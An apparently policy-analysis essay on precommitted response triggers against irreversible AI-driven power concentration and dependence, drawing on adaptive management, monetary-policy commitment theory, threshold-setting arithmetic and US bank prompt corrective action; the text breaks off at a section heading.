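# Precommitted Response Triggers for Signs That the AI Transition Is Becoming Irreversible

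## What a precommitted trigger is and what it consists of

A precommitted response trigger is a rule, fixed in advance, that requires someone to take a named action if a measurement reaches a certain level. Land agencies, competition authorities and parliaments already use such rules, and since 2023 several AI companies have written them for models that could help people build weapons or mount cyberattacks. A newer idea is to use them against the danger that the spread of AI might give a few organisations so much power, or make societies so dependent on particular AI systems, that nobody could later undo the arrangement. A trigger would require someone to act while it could still be undone.

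Suppose a country adopted a rule that if one company holds more than 20 percent of frontier computing power (the chips behind the most capable AI models), a public inquiry into its position must open within 60 days. The example is invented and the number is arbitrary, but the rule is short enough to examine part by part.

### The parts of a trigger

The company's share of computing power is the rule's reversibility indicator, a measurement meant to show how hard it would be to undo an arrangement of power or dependence. The threshold, the value that triggers a response, is 20 percent, and the response is the inquiry. A monitor, perhaps a statistics office, measures the indicator and publishes it. A certifier formally declares that the company has crossed the threshold. An enforcer, here perhaps the competition authority, carries out the response. One body could do all three jobs, but they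 are different. For example, a monitor may honestly report a share "somewhere between 17 and 24 percent", and someone with the authority to certify must then decide whether that counts as crossing the threshold.

A careful drafter would add two more parts, an escape clause and an end date. The escape clause lets the enforcer skip the response under a stated condition, such as the company having already agreed to sell the excess. The end date makes the rule lapse unless the legislature renews it, which matters because holding a fifth of the world's chips may mean something quite different in ten years.

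The same trigger could open one inquiry, none or two, depending on how "holds" and "frontier computing power" are defined. If ownership counts, the trigger would apply to Google, which owns around 25 percent of all AI computing power sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* But OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from cloud providers, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) explains. If use counts, the trigger would probably apply to nobody, because Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, probably the largest user at the end of 2025, used only 10 to 15 percent of the world's working supply. If only use among the five leading developers counts, the trigger would apply to both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Epoch AI's median estimates put the five developers' total at the equivalent of about 6.1 million Nvidia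 H100 chips, with OpenAI using 28 percent, Google DeepMind 26 percent and Anthropic 19 percent, just under the threshold.

Any threshold will sometimes trigger a response when there is no real danger (a false alarm) or fail to trigger one when there is (a missed alarm). Lowering the threshold reduces missed alarms but increases false ones. A correct alarm can also come too late. Lead time is the time between the crossing of a threshold and the point after which the response no longer works. If a rule requires an inquiry that takes two years, and the company under inquiry becomes too powerful to challenge in one, the rule fails even though everyone obeyed it.

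The clearest general definition comes from US public land management. *Decision-making Triggers in Adaptive Management* (Nie and Schultz, 2011) describes a trigger as a "pre-negotiated commitment" by an agency that specifies what it will do if monitoring shows x or y. Adaptive management means adjusting the use of a forest or river as data come in. Agencies like the approach because it leaves them flexible, and critics distrust it for the same reason. Triggers were a way to keep that flexibility while committing the agency to specific actions. Nie and Schultz's later journal article of the same title (2012) adds that a trigger also specifies when the agency will act.

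### Reversibility as a matter of degree

Any loss is in a sense irreversible because time runs one way, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out in *Irreversibility* (2010). One way to make the term useful, on Sunstein's account, is to understand it in terms of option value, which is the value of taking precautions now to keep choices open for an uncertain future. On that view, precautions that preserve reversibility can be worthwhile even while the present arrangement works well.

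Pols and Romijn (2013), in *Irreversible Social Change*, instead define irreversibility relative to a party. A change is irreversible for a party if its effects will last at least the party's lifetime, the party neither has nor can acquire the means to undo them, and the change destroys something that has no substitute or creates something that has no equivalent. A new law can be irreversible for a citizen but reversible for the government that passed it. Their main case is Tanzania, which gave foreign investors 99-year leases on land. The country may one day take the land back, but the loss is permanent for the smallholders who farmed it.

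For designing triggers, it is more useful to treat reversibility as a matter of degree, which depends on how much undoing an arrangement would cost, how long it would take and whose consent it would need. A city that can drop its AI supplier at three months' notice is in a reversible position. A ministry that has dismissed its caseworkers might need years to train new ones, though it could still afford to. Consent is the easiest of these factors to overlook. An arrangement may be cheap and quick to undo on paper, but if the only party able to undo it profits from it, everyone else depends on that party's agreement.

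Irreversibility can be a matter of degree and still have a sharp threshold. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold", a point beyond which ordinary institutions can no longer rebuild the human expertise they have lost, because rebuilding would cost too much compared with using the AI. Where that point lies for any real institution is an open question. The threshold in a trigger is different, and Nichols, Eaton and Martin (2014) draw the relevant distinction in *Thresholds for conservation and management*. They define an ecological threshold as a value at which a small change alters how the system behaves, and a decision threshold as a value at which a small change alters what the managers do. A trigger uses a decision threshold, which people choose, whereas an ecological threshold exists whether or not anyone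 knows where it is. A sensible decision threshold is well short of the suspected reversibility threshold, and the distance between the two is the lead time.

### Three running examples

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, describe the outcome that such triggers are meant to prevent. AI lets one actor or a small group gain enough power to severely disempower most people, and the new order then becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. The three developments used as examples below come from their list of ways this might happen.

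Frontier concentration is the degree to which a few organisations hold the most capable AI, or the computing power behind it. The opening rule falls into this category. A monitor might publish a series like Epoch AI's, which shows that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 63 percent of AI computing power in early 2024 and 71 percent at the end of 2025.

Fallback capacity means the people, skills, stocks or systems that could take over if an AI system or its supplier were withdrawn. A trigger might require a hospital to schedule regular work without AI once the share of its radiologists who can read scans unaided falls below a set level. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a mathematical model of skill loss that gives some reason to act before the skill is gone. In the model, a society that has handed a skill over entirely to AI cannot recover it through policy alone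 if the AI later disappears. Requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks without AI preserved 92 percent more capability in the model than the baseline when the AI was highly capable. The model's central prediction, that skills are harder to regain than to lose, still needs testing on actual workers.

The third example is collapsing electoral competition, in which elections continue but the opposition loses any real chance of winning. Stead and Hobbs describe how someone with privileged access to the AI systems inside a state's administration, police and information networks could overwhelm the checks that normally restrain a government. A trigger might require neighbouring states to meet to consult if an independent index of electoral competition falls by a set amount between two elections.

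### How much a trigger leaves to later judgment

Triggers differ most in how much is left to decide after the monitor reports. A self-executing trigger takes effect without a further decision. A rebuttable presumption shifts the burden of proof to the party that wants no response. Procedural duties leave more open, because the authority must follow a procedure but uses its own judgment to decide the outcome. The table applies each form to the opening rule.

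| Form | What follows when a company passes 20 percent | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Self-executing trigger | The inquiry opens by day 60 without anyone ordering it | Only disputes about the measurement |
| Rebuttable presumption | The inquiry opens unless the company shows that its share does no harm | Whether the company's evidence is good enough |
| Duty to decide by a date | The authority must rule for or against an inquiry within 60 days | The ruling |
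| Duty to explain inaction | The authority may decline to act but must publish its reasons | The ruling, and how good the reasons have to be |
| Duty to consult | The authority must hear the company, other regulators or other governments | Everything except whether the meeting takes place |

Real rules seldom fit neatly into one category, because judgment can enter through any part of the trigger. Nie and Schultz collected several examples from American land plans. At the Pinedale Anticline gas field in Wyoming, a 15 percent fall in the mule deer population obliged the federal land agency to respond, but the agency could choose from a list of responses that ran from improving habitat to buying out leases. The salmon plan for the Columbia River had a firmer response but a vaguer threshold. A "significant decline" in the fish would lead to "rapid response actions" in four named areas, but somebody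 would have to decide what counted as significant. A drafter can therefore make a rule look firm while keeping discretion by leaving one part of it vague.

Strict wording also doesn't guarantee that a trigger will be obeyed. A precommitment is a step taken now that makes a later choice harder to avoid or reverse, so a trigger is precommitted only to the extent that ignoring it has consequences for someone. A duty to explain inaction, in a country where the press is attentive and courts review the explanation, may be more binding than a self-executing rule that a majority can quickly repeal.

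### Alarms, red lines and sunset clauses

An alarm alerts people that something is happening but does not commit them to a response. Intelligence services raise alarms using a method called indications and warning, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* adapts to AI that escapes human control. The method distinguishes indicators, which are behaviours that would in theory signal trouble, from indications, which are documented cases of those behaviours. It also helps an organisation agree on its responses before a situation becomes critical. Once the organisation binds itself to one of those responses, the alarm becomes part of a trigger.

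A red line marks a state of affairs that nobody may bring about. Nie and Schultz treat it as one colour of a traffic light. A red light corresponds to a legal standard that an agency must not breach, while a yellow light shows that a protected resource is suffering and calls for more protection or a slower pace. A green light allows an activity to start, as in Montana's wolf plan, which allowed hunting to begin once the state had more than 20 breeding pairs. Nie and Schultz warn against relying on legal limits alone, since a resource is often already in crisis by the time someone crosses one. This warning applies with more force to entrenched power, and the useful triggers are mostly yellow, because by the time a red line is crossed the people who would have to defend it may have lost the means to do so.

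A sunset clause takes effect on a set date, whatever any indicator shows. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a proposal for spreading power among states, companies, people and AI systems, includes sunset clauses that would end AI systems' authority to make decisions unless someone renewed it. A sunset clause needs no monitor and avoids disputes over measurement, but it cannot react if the danger arrives early. Triggers and sunset clauses are easy to combine, and the end date in the opening rule is itself a sunset clause on the trigger.

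### When the danger is entrenched power

In AI policy, triggers are usually called if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky set out the form in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment: if a model has capability X, then "risk mitigations Y must be in place", and the developer delays the model if they are not. In his example, X is the ability to coach a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, and Y is protection against both misuse by customers and theft of the model. Companies can adopt such commitments voluntarily, or regulators can enforce them. The primer also allows for a buffer, so that the response begins when tests show a model nearing the dangerous capability. As *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) points out, one advantage of these commitments is that they settle who acts and how without anyone having to predict when.

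Nearly all of this work concerns what models can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) tabulates the frameworks of twelve developers, and the risks they cover are mostly biological and other weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that acts or improves itself autonomously. A few add manipulation or unlawful discrimination, but none lists concentration of power. In the wider field, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, only a few dozen people are known to be working on AI-driven concentration of power, and it is too early to say what works.

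The same form of trigger is easy enough to apply to power, but it assumes that the enforcer stays as strong when the indicator rises, and that assumption does not carry over. A regulator is no weaker after a laboratory finds that its model can help build a weapon. But a company or government that tightens its grip may gain control of the response meant to restrain it. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, draws on the economist Luigi Zingales's argument that a firm dominant in its market can afford to buy political influence and has good reason to do so, and that the influence then protects its dominance.

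The problem takes a different form in each running example. Under the opening rule, the monitor would depend on the companies for its numbers. OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has directly disclosed its computing capacity over time in terms of electrical power, so Epoch AI has to estimate much of the rest from financial filings and outside estimates. In the fallback capacity example, the ministry that let its experts go may also have to certify that it can no longer manage without the AI system, and it may have nobody left who can judge whether that is true. The electoral case is the hardest, because a government that is closing down electoral competition may appoint the certifier, command the enforcer and have the votes to repeal the rule.

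One remedy is for the drafters to put the enforcer out of the restrained party's reach, in a court or a foreign capital, though it may have less power to act there. The other is to set the threshold low enough that the response begins while the enforcer is still independent, and accept more false alarms.

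## The case for deciding the response in advance, and the case against

A government worried about entrenched power could simply wait, and choose a response if the danger appears. The argument for choosing one beforehand has four premises:

- Undoing an arrangement of power or dependence costs more the longer it lasts.
- The people who decide later will be weaker, captured by the party they should restrain, or tempted to wait.
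- Someone can state a useful threshold today.
- The commitment will hold.

Whether commitments hold depends on what stops people from breaking them. *Parchment and Politics*, a law review article, compares this to the ropes that tied Ulysses to his mast and considers what takes their place. The premise that commitments hold therefore has to be checked against the historical record, while the other three premises can be tested by argument.

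### The cost of waiting

Suppose a health ministry is about to hand all its scan reading to one AI supplier and dismiss its radiologists, a step it could not undo. The step has a 60 percent chance of gaining $100 million and a 40 percent chance of losing $120 million. Its expected value is $12 million (0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120), so a simple cost-benefit analysis favours going ahead. But suppose the ministry can keep the radiologists for another year at a cost of $5 million, and will know by then which outcome it faces. It will then go ahead only if it would gain, which raises the expected value to $55 million (0.6 × 100 − 5).

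*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes two ways economists measure the benefit of waiting. The first, the Dixit–Pindyck option value, is the net gain from waiting, 55 − 12 = 43. The second, quasi-option value, is the value of what the ministry learns, given that it waits. If it waited and learned nothing, it would pay 5 for a step worth 12 and end up with 7, so the learning is worth 55 − 7 = 48. Quasi-option value goes back to *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and to work by Claude Henry in the same year. Arrow and Fisher had in mind wild land that nobody could restore after development. The OECD gives three conditions for the concept to apply: uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more.

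Waiting remains worthwhile even if the ministry's figures change a good deal. It is the better choice as long as the loss from delay is below 48. If the extra year has only a probability q of revealing the answer, the expected value of waiting is 7 + 48q, which exceeds the 12 expected from not waiting once q is above about 10 percent.

This is a strong argument for keeping the radiologists, but a weaker one for a trigger, because it applies only where an arrangement becomes harder to reverse over time. Dismissed radiologists take other jobs and get out of practice, but a company's share of computing power may shrink without intervention as rivals build data centres. The law professor Martin Skladany argues in *Adaptive AI Laws* that problems in general become harder to stop as they grow, because they involve more people, become more entangled and take more resources to fix. That is plausible,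 but a drafter can't infer from it how quickly a particular problem will become harder to stop.

The best objection to a precommitted trigger is that the commitment is also hard to reverse, so a government that is still learning has a reason to put it off. *Dynamic Commitment and Incomplete Policy Rules* (Haubrich and Ritter 1995) models a government that chooses each year between adopting a permanent zero-inflation rule and keeping its discretion. In the paper's numerical example, a government that had to choose once and for all would pick the rule whatever the state of the economy. If it can commit later, it prefers discretion 30.1 percent of the time, and raising the variance of economic shocks by a tenth increases that to 35.4 percent. The objection is strong for AI because its future is very uncertain.

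It supports only a short delay, though. In the original example, the chance that the government goes five years without committing is about 0.25 percent. The example also assumes that a government that waits this year will be just as able to commit next year, which people who worry about entrenched power doubt, and that the rule lasts forever, whereas a trigger can have an end date. Haubrich and Ritter also consider commitments that a government can reverse at a cost, and find that governments are slow to abandon rules they have, which is a good reason to include an end date.

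Some responses are easier to undo than others. A competition authority can close an inquiry, but it can hardly put a company back together after breaking it up. Low thresholds should therefore trigger inquiries and disclosure, while break-ups should require stronger evidence.

### Who decides later

According to Fischer (1988), economists had no good argument until 1977 against trusting whoever is in office to choose the right response when the time comes. Discretion seemed at least as good as any rule, because an authority with discretion could always do what the rule would have required.

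*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) makes a case for deciding in advance. Its simplest example is a flood plain where nobody should build houses. If people build there anyway, the government's best course is to protect them with dams and levees. People build because they expect this protection.

Suppose the houses are worth 20 to their owners, a levee costs the government 30, and a flood would do 50 of damage. Once the houses are built, it makes sense for the government to spend 30 to prevent a loss of 50, but society ends up 10 worse off than if nobody had built. If the owners had expected no levee, they would not have built, because they would have been risking 50 to gain 20.

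This is time inconsistency, where the best policy to announce beforehand is no longer the best one to carry out when the time comes. Kydland and Prescott prove the general point with a two-period model. In the second period, the government takes people's earlier actions as given and chooses the best policy from there. It ignores how expectations of its choice affected those actions. Its choice is the best overall only if those expectations had no effect, or if the effect did not matter to society.

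Dependence on AI could develop in the same way. If a supplier expects the state to excuse almost anything once hospitals rely on its system, it has a reason to make them rely on it quickly. A hospital that expects a rescue has little reason to pay for radiologists it rarely uses. A rule known in advance could change both incentives, provided suppliers and hospitals believe the state will follow it.

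Kydland and Prescott say that their case for rules does not rest on policymakers being "stupid or evil". Regulatory capture is a separate reason to decide early. Skladany warns that if lawmakers wait too long, a new technology may create billionaires ready to capture the regulation that follows.

Deciding early also helps because parties agree more readily to a rule before they know whom it will hurt. Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, argues similarly that parties that expect to move in and out of power are better off if they all give up partisan swings in monetary policy.

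With AI, people already know partly whom a rule would affect. Everyone knows that the 20 percent rule would affect Google if it counted ownership, but if it counted use, each developer could still see it as protection against the others.

The usual image for such self-restraint is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The philosopher Jon Elster made the story a standard reference in the study of commitment. In *Ulysses Revisited*, he explains that people bind themselves to guard against passion, changes in their preferences and time inconsistency. They may remove an option, make it harder or slower to take, or avoid finding out that it exists.

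The story of Ulysses has also long been used to argue for constitutions. Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) quotes Spinoza, who compared Ulysses to kings who tell their judges to disregard even the king's own orders if those break established law. But SKEMA's *Ulysses Bound to His Mast* explains that Elster corrects this comparison in the same book, because Ulysses bound himself, whereas a constitutional assembly mainly binds later generations, who never agreed to be bound.

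The correction leads to the best objection to binding later decision-makers. Pelc (2026), in an essay also called *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the crew know which Ulysses to trust, the one who gave the order or the one begging them to untie him. The answer is easy in the story because the second is under a spell. But a parliament elected in 2032 will have its own mandate and will know far more about AI than today's, so calling its change of mind a temptation assumes that the earlier parliament was right. People may also write a rule to constrain others rather than themselves. A cloud company, for instance, might lobby for a limit on the use of computing power, knowing that it owns far more than it uses.

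An end date partly answers the objection that a trigger lets one parliament bind a later one. Thomas Jefferson denied that the dead had any rights over the living, but he accepted that a generation could bind itself with a constitution that expired when it did. The form of the trigger also matters, since a duty to explain inaction takes no decision away from the later parliament, while an automatic forced sale takes away a large one. A trigger that protects competitive elections protects voters' power to change their minds, including about the trigger. The objection therefore applies most to rules that fix an outcome rather than keep later choices open.

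### Stating a threshold under uncertainty

The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* recounts an older argument for rules. Milton Friedman argued that policymakers with poor information and imperfect tools could destabilise an economy even with the best intentions, so he wanted the money supply to grow at a fixed rate. But officials who know too little to steer an economy, or an AI transition, may also know too little to choose the right number in advance.

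Lohmann takes this difficulty seriously. Economists did not foresee German unification, and their models are regularly wrong. A central bank told to keep inflation at two percent should sometimes miss the target, for example during a war or a bank run. But if the bank may miss it whenever circumstances justify doing so, the exception could grow to include helping the government before an election.

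Lohmann had proposed a solution in a 1992 model. A government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does, and keeps the power to override the banker at a fixed political penalty. A moderate penalty makes the banker strict in normal times and flexible in extreme ones. Without any penalty, the government would override the banker whenever it liked, and the appointment would be pointless. If the penalty were so large that the government would never override, the bank would hold inflation down even in a disaster.

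Suppose overriding the bank would do the government 10 units of harm. In a mild recession the bank's strictness does 4 units of harm, so the government tolerates it. In a severe crisis it would do 30, so the government would override the bank. The banker foresees this and relaxes policy just enough to reduce the harm to 10, at which point the government gains nothing by overriding. The government gets most of the flexibility it wants without using its power.

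The same idea can work as an escape clause in a trigger. The inquiry might open automatically at 20 percent unless a minister cancels it and defends the cancellation before parliament. If the company passed 20 percent only because a fire had shut down a rival's data centre, the minister would have a good reason to cancel and could put up with the embarrassment. The threshold then doesn't have to be right every time, as long as cancelling is embarrassing enough that ministers rarely do it.

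Mihov and Sibert (2002), in *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees*, doubt that anyone can tune such a system. Lohmann's result assumes that the government can choose both the banker's preferences and the exact cost of an override. Real escape clauses are also vague. The British Treasury may instruct the Bank of England in "extreme economic circumstances", but people will disagree about which circumstances are extreme, so an opportunistic government could use the power in milder ones.

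A penalty for cancelling makes the vagueness less damaging, because a minister who cancels on a pretext still faces it. The size of the penalty depends on who is watching. Lohmann notes that ordinary voters can punish a government severely but seldom follow technical targets, while experts can judge an excuse but have less power to punish. A company's share of computing power is also a technical figure, so a minister might face very little punishment for cancelling the inquiry. The drafters could increase the penalty by requiring a recorded vote. They could also keep the rule simple, as Kydland and Prescott recommend, so that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from it.

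Another common criticism is that if-then planning only reacts. If a rule requires proof of serious harm before anyone acts, the first proof may be a catastrophe. This is a fair criticism of some thresholds, but thresholds can also be based on early signs. A hospital could act only after an outage leaves patients undiagnosed, or it could act when too few radiologists can still read scans unaided. Using the early sign means paying for tests before anyone has shown that there is a problem, and accepting more false alarms, because earlier signs are likely to be more weakly linked to the harm.

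### Laws that adapt automatically

Skladany makes the broadest case for applying this approach to AI. Legislatures would pass laws now that take effect only if AI develops in certain ways or has certain effects. One set of laws would increase unemployment benefits or raise taxes on the rich if job losses mounted, and another would improve sick leave and cut corporate subsidies if jobs grew. Some laws would have a single threshold, such as one that bans training AI on human behavioural weaknesses once models reach a set benchmark. Others would use sliding scales, such as one that raises taxes on the wealthy as inequality rises.

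Skladany expects three benefits. Lawmakers could act before problems get out of control. They would have to think through several possible futures instead of putting off the subject because the future is uncertain. AI companies would also know what rules to expect. Skladany thinks voluntary if-then commitments are not enough because they do not cover every company, carry no penalties and let private firms decide how much safety is enough.

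Sliding scales are the most useful part of the proposal for anyone who doubts that a good threshold can be stated now. A small measurement error changes the response only slightly on a sliding scale, whereas with a single threshold it can decide whether there is any response. But many of Skladany's thresholds are still unspecified. For example, AI-run laboratories might face a ban "after a certain point", which someone would still have to choose.

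The employment laws raise a further problem, because they depend on what caused the job losses. If a law counts only jobs lost to AI, a certifier has to separate them from jobs lost to a recession or foreign competition. If it counts all lost jobs, an ordinary recession will trigger it. Job losses are also a late sign, because the harm has begun by the time anyone can count them.

Capture of the legislature is the hardest test for precommitted laws. Skladany stresses that legislators could always amend the laws as technology or society changed, which answers much of the worry about binding later generations and makes early commitment less risky. But a legislature captured by the billionaires Skladany fears could amend them too. The laws would still change what happens when nobody acts. A company would have to win a vote to stop a response, whereas without the laws its opponents would have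 to win one to get it. This makes stopping a response harder in a divided legislature and more visible in any legislature.

A drafter could strengthen that protection by delaying amendments. Kydland and Prescott suggested that Congress might legislate monetary and fiscal rules that took effect only after two years. If repealing an AI trigger also took two years, a newly captured majority could not cancel a response that was already due. An honest majority that found a mistake in the threshold would have to wait just as long unless it could declare an emergency, and a captured majority could try to use that exception too.

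## Choosing an indicator and setting its threshold

The 20 percent in the opening rule was arbitrary. To choose a better number, a drafter can start by estimating how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### The cost of being wrong

Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed one. If the probability of real danger is p, responding has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, because the response achieves nothing when there is no danger. Doing nothing has an expected cost of pM. Responding is therefore the better choice when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which is the same as

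p > F / (F + M)

If M is nine times F, the cutoff is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. The authority should then respond even to a danger that is just over 10 percent likely, and accept that most such responses will turn out to be unnecessary.

The cutoff depends on the response, since F is much larger for a break-up than for an inquiry. If F is as large as M, the cutoff rises to 0.5. The cutoff also rises when the response comes late, because M counts only the harm that the response would have prevented. If an inquiry comes so late that M shrinks to a tenth of its former size, the cutoff rises from 0.1 to about 0.53.

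### What an alarm is worth

An alarm raises the estimated probability that a company is dangerous, but the size of the increase depends on how common dangerous companies are. Suppose that 5 percent of the companies a monitor watches will entrench themselves, and that the indicator raises an alarm for 80 percent of these and, wrongly, for 10 percent of the others. Out of 1,000 companies, 40 of the 50 dangerous ones would set off the alarm, as would 95 of the 950 harmless ones. An alarm would therefore be right 40 times out of 135, or about 30 percent of the time. If an inquiry requires a 10 percent probability of danger and a break-up requires 50 percent, the alarm would justify only the inquiry.

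The 5 percent is the least well-supported number here, because there are no past AI transitions from which to estimate it. If the true figure were 1 percent, an alarm would be right about 7 percent of the time, and if it were 20 percent, 67 percent of the time. The inquiry is worthwhile at any starting figure above about 1.4 percent, so people who disagree a lot about the danger could still agree to hold one. The break-up is worthwhile only above 11 percent.

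If a second, equally accurate indicator also raises an alarm, the probability of danger rises from 30 to 77 percent. But this assumes that the two indicators make unrelated errors, which is unlikely if, say, both rely on the same company filings.

The drafter can also move the threshold. Suppose a stricter one catches only 50 percent of the dangerous companies but gives false alarms for 1 percent of the others. Out of 1,000 companies, it misses 25 dangerous ones instead of 10 and raises about 10 false alarms instead of 95. If missing a dangerous company is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the looser threshold is better, with a total harm of 185 against about 235, counting each false alarm as 1. If the two errors are equally bad, the stricter threshold is better, with a total of about 35 against 105.

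The National Research Council's *Assessment of the Scientific Information for the Radiation Exposure Screening and Education* (2005) addresses the same problem in medical screening with the ROC curve, which plots the share of real cases a test catches against the share of healthy people it wrongly flags. The best threshold is where the curve has a particular slope. In the example above, with M nine times F, that slope is about 2.1 (0.95 ÷ (0.05 × 9)), so the drafter should keep loosening the threshold as long as each extra percentage point of false alarms adds at least 2.1 points of detection.

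### Leaving enough time

A threshold must also leave time for the response to work. Suppose nobody can reverse a company's dominance once its share of computing power passes 60 percent. If the share rises by 6 points a year and the response takes three years, it will rise by 18 points in the meantime, so the threshold can be at most 42 percent. If the share rises by 12 points a year, the threshold can be at most 24 percent.

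The three years have to cover everything from measurement to the end of any court case. If the monitor's figures are a year old when it publishes them, the response takes four years rather than three, and the two thresholds fall to 36 and 12 percent.

Since nobody knows the future growth rate, a cautious drafter would assume the fastest plausible one. Alternatively, the rule could require a response once the current share plus three years of growth at the latest annual rate reaches 60 percent. This rule adapts to the pace of events, but it magnifies measurement errors. If each year's figure may be wrong by 3 points, the projected share may be wrong by as much as 21 points.

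A lower threshold gives more lead time but causes more false alarms. Most companies that reach 24 percent may never come near 60, and if the only effective response is a break-up that takes three years, there may be no good threshold for triggering it.

### Prompt corrective action

American banking has a long record of what happens when a law ties mandatory responses to an indicator. More than 2,900 federally insured banks and savings institutions failed in the 1980s and early 1990s, and critics blamed regulators for acting too late, according to *Deposit Insurance* (2007), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

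An earlier report, GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991), examined 72 banks that were struggling to meet capital standards. A bank's capital is roughly what it owns minus what it owes, so it measures how much the bank can lose before it can't repay its depositors. Regulators preferred to work informally with bank managers, and GAO judged that they should have been tougher in 37 of the 72 cases. Regulators had used the strongest measures available on 15 of the 22 banks that both rebuilt their capital and fixed the underlying problem. They had held back with 14 of the 20 banks that did neither. Toughness may not explain the whole difference, since regulators may also have held back where they thought a bank was beyond help.

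Congress acted that December. The aim of the new law, set out in the U.S. Code's *Prompt corrective action* section, is to resolve banks' problems at the lowest long-term cost to the Deposit Insurance Fund, which repays depositors when a bank fails. The law requires regulators to sort banks into five categories by capital. These were the ratios in force during the 2008 financial crisis:

| Category | Total capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets | Core capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets | Core capital, as a share of average total assets |
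|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | Below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Below 3% |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | |

A bank must meet all three ratios to count as well or adequately capitalised. An undercapitalised bank must carry out a plan to restore its capital. The regulator's measures must become more severe as capital falls, and may include dismissing directors. Regulators generally have to close a critically undercapitalised bank within 90 days. But the bank's main regulator and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the fund, can agree on another course if they document why it would serve the law's purpose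 better.

The system looked successful for 15 years. The number of banks in the bottom three categories fell from 1,235 in 1992 to 14 in 2005. GAO reviewed 18 banks that had been through the process and found that 15 had cost the fund nothing. But the economy was strong for most of this time, so the rule had not faced a serious test.

GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) found that every bank that had gone through the prompt corrective action process for capital deficiencies and failed since 2008 had still caused a loss to the deposit insurance fund. From the start of 2006 to September 2010, 569 banks fell into the bottom three capital categories. Of these, 270 failed, 46 merged or closed at little or no cost to the fund, 223 were still in trouble at the end of the period, and only 30 had recovered.

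The failed banks' median loss to the fund was 27.7 percent of their assets, compared with 29.1 percent for 25 banks that failed without entering the process. After allowing for the banks' financial condition, GAO estimated that the process had reduced losses by 1 to 3 percent of assets, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

This is a poor result, but the figures leave out any banks that avoided trouble by raising capital early to stay out of the bottom categories.

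### Why the alarm came late

Capital is a lagging indicator: it worsens only after other things have gone wrong. The 1991 GAO report had already described the sequence. Weak managers adopt poor lending policies, which lead to bad loans. Borrowers default, and a period of poor earnings then runs down the bank's capital. GAO selected 72 banks for their low capital, and examiners had already reported serious earnings problems at 71 percent of them.

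A bank can also decline too fast for regulators to respond in a series of steps. Of the 270 banks that failed after entering the process, 40 percent were already below the "undercapitalised" level when they entered it. Nearly half of all the failed banks had been undercapitalised for no more than two quarters.

Some indicators gave earlier warning than capital ratios. GAO found that a large rise in bad loans (one standard deviation) increased a bank's chance of failing within a year from about 2.8 to 7.8 percent. Regulators had put 82.5 percent of 252 failed banks on watch lists in the two years before failure, with a median warning of 631 days. Yet among 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, 28 percent had faced no other enforcement action until the last 90 days. That share fell to 8 percent for later failures. Regulators did not have to act when a bank went on a watch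 list, and the capital ratios that did require action were breached when little time was left.

Congress had tried to cover the earlier signs with a companion section of the 1991 law, which required regulators to set numerical standards for the quality of a bank's assets and earnings. In 1994 Congress dropped the requirement that the standards be numerical and let regulators decide when to use the section, which they seldom did.

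Regulators said that prompt corrective action was a backstop when other measures stalled, and that it helped state regulators who were under pressure to be lenient to close banks. They said the 90-day deadline gave potential buyers time to study a failing bank, which led to higher bids, and that banks held extra capital to stay clear of the thresholds. On the losses, they argued that the system was never meant for a collapse as steep as that of 2008. The Federal Reserve added that troubled banks could not raise new capital in a crisis. GAO replied that a crisis is the most serious test of such a rule.

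GAO has the stronger argument in that exchange, but the regulators' other points show that a late trigger can still be useful in banking. It would be less useful against entrenched power because, unlike a failing bank, entrenched power is hardest to act against at the last threshold.

In 2013, according to GAO, regulators raised the capital ratios but added no triggers based on anything else. Ten years later, Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed within days of each other, at an estimated cost to the deposit insurance fund of $22.5 billion. Both had looked strong on capital three months earlier, according to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024). Silicon Valley Bank's parent company had a capital ratio of 12 percent, above the average for banks of its size.

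The capital indicator was usually late in 2008, and it gave no warning before Silicon Valley Bank and Signature failed. Both banks showed other warning signs. From 2019 to 2021, Silicon Valley Bank's assets grew by 198 percent and Signature's by 134 percent, compared with a median of 33 percent for similar banks. Both relied heavily on uninsured deposits, which customers tend to withdraw at the first sign of trouble. Examiners had raised concerns about both banks since 2018, but the Federal Reserve was still preparing an enforcement action when Silicon Valley Bank failed, and the FDIC took one against Signature only the day before it closed.

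GAO asked Congress to consider requiring triggers based on indicators other than capital, but reports that Congress had not acted by February 2026. FDIC officials thought such triggers would cost little and help banks avoid the mistakes of 2023, but warned that the signs that mattered in past crises might not matter in the next. This problem is even bigger for AI, because there is no past crisis of entrenched power from which to choose indicators.

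### Goodhart's law and cliff effects

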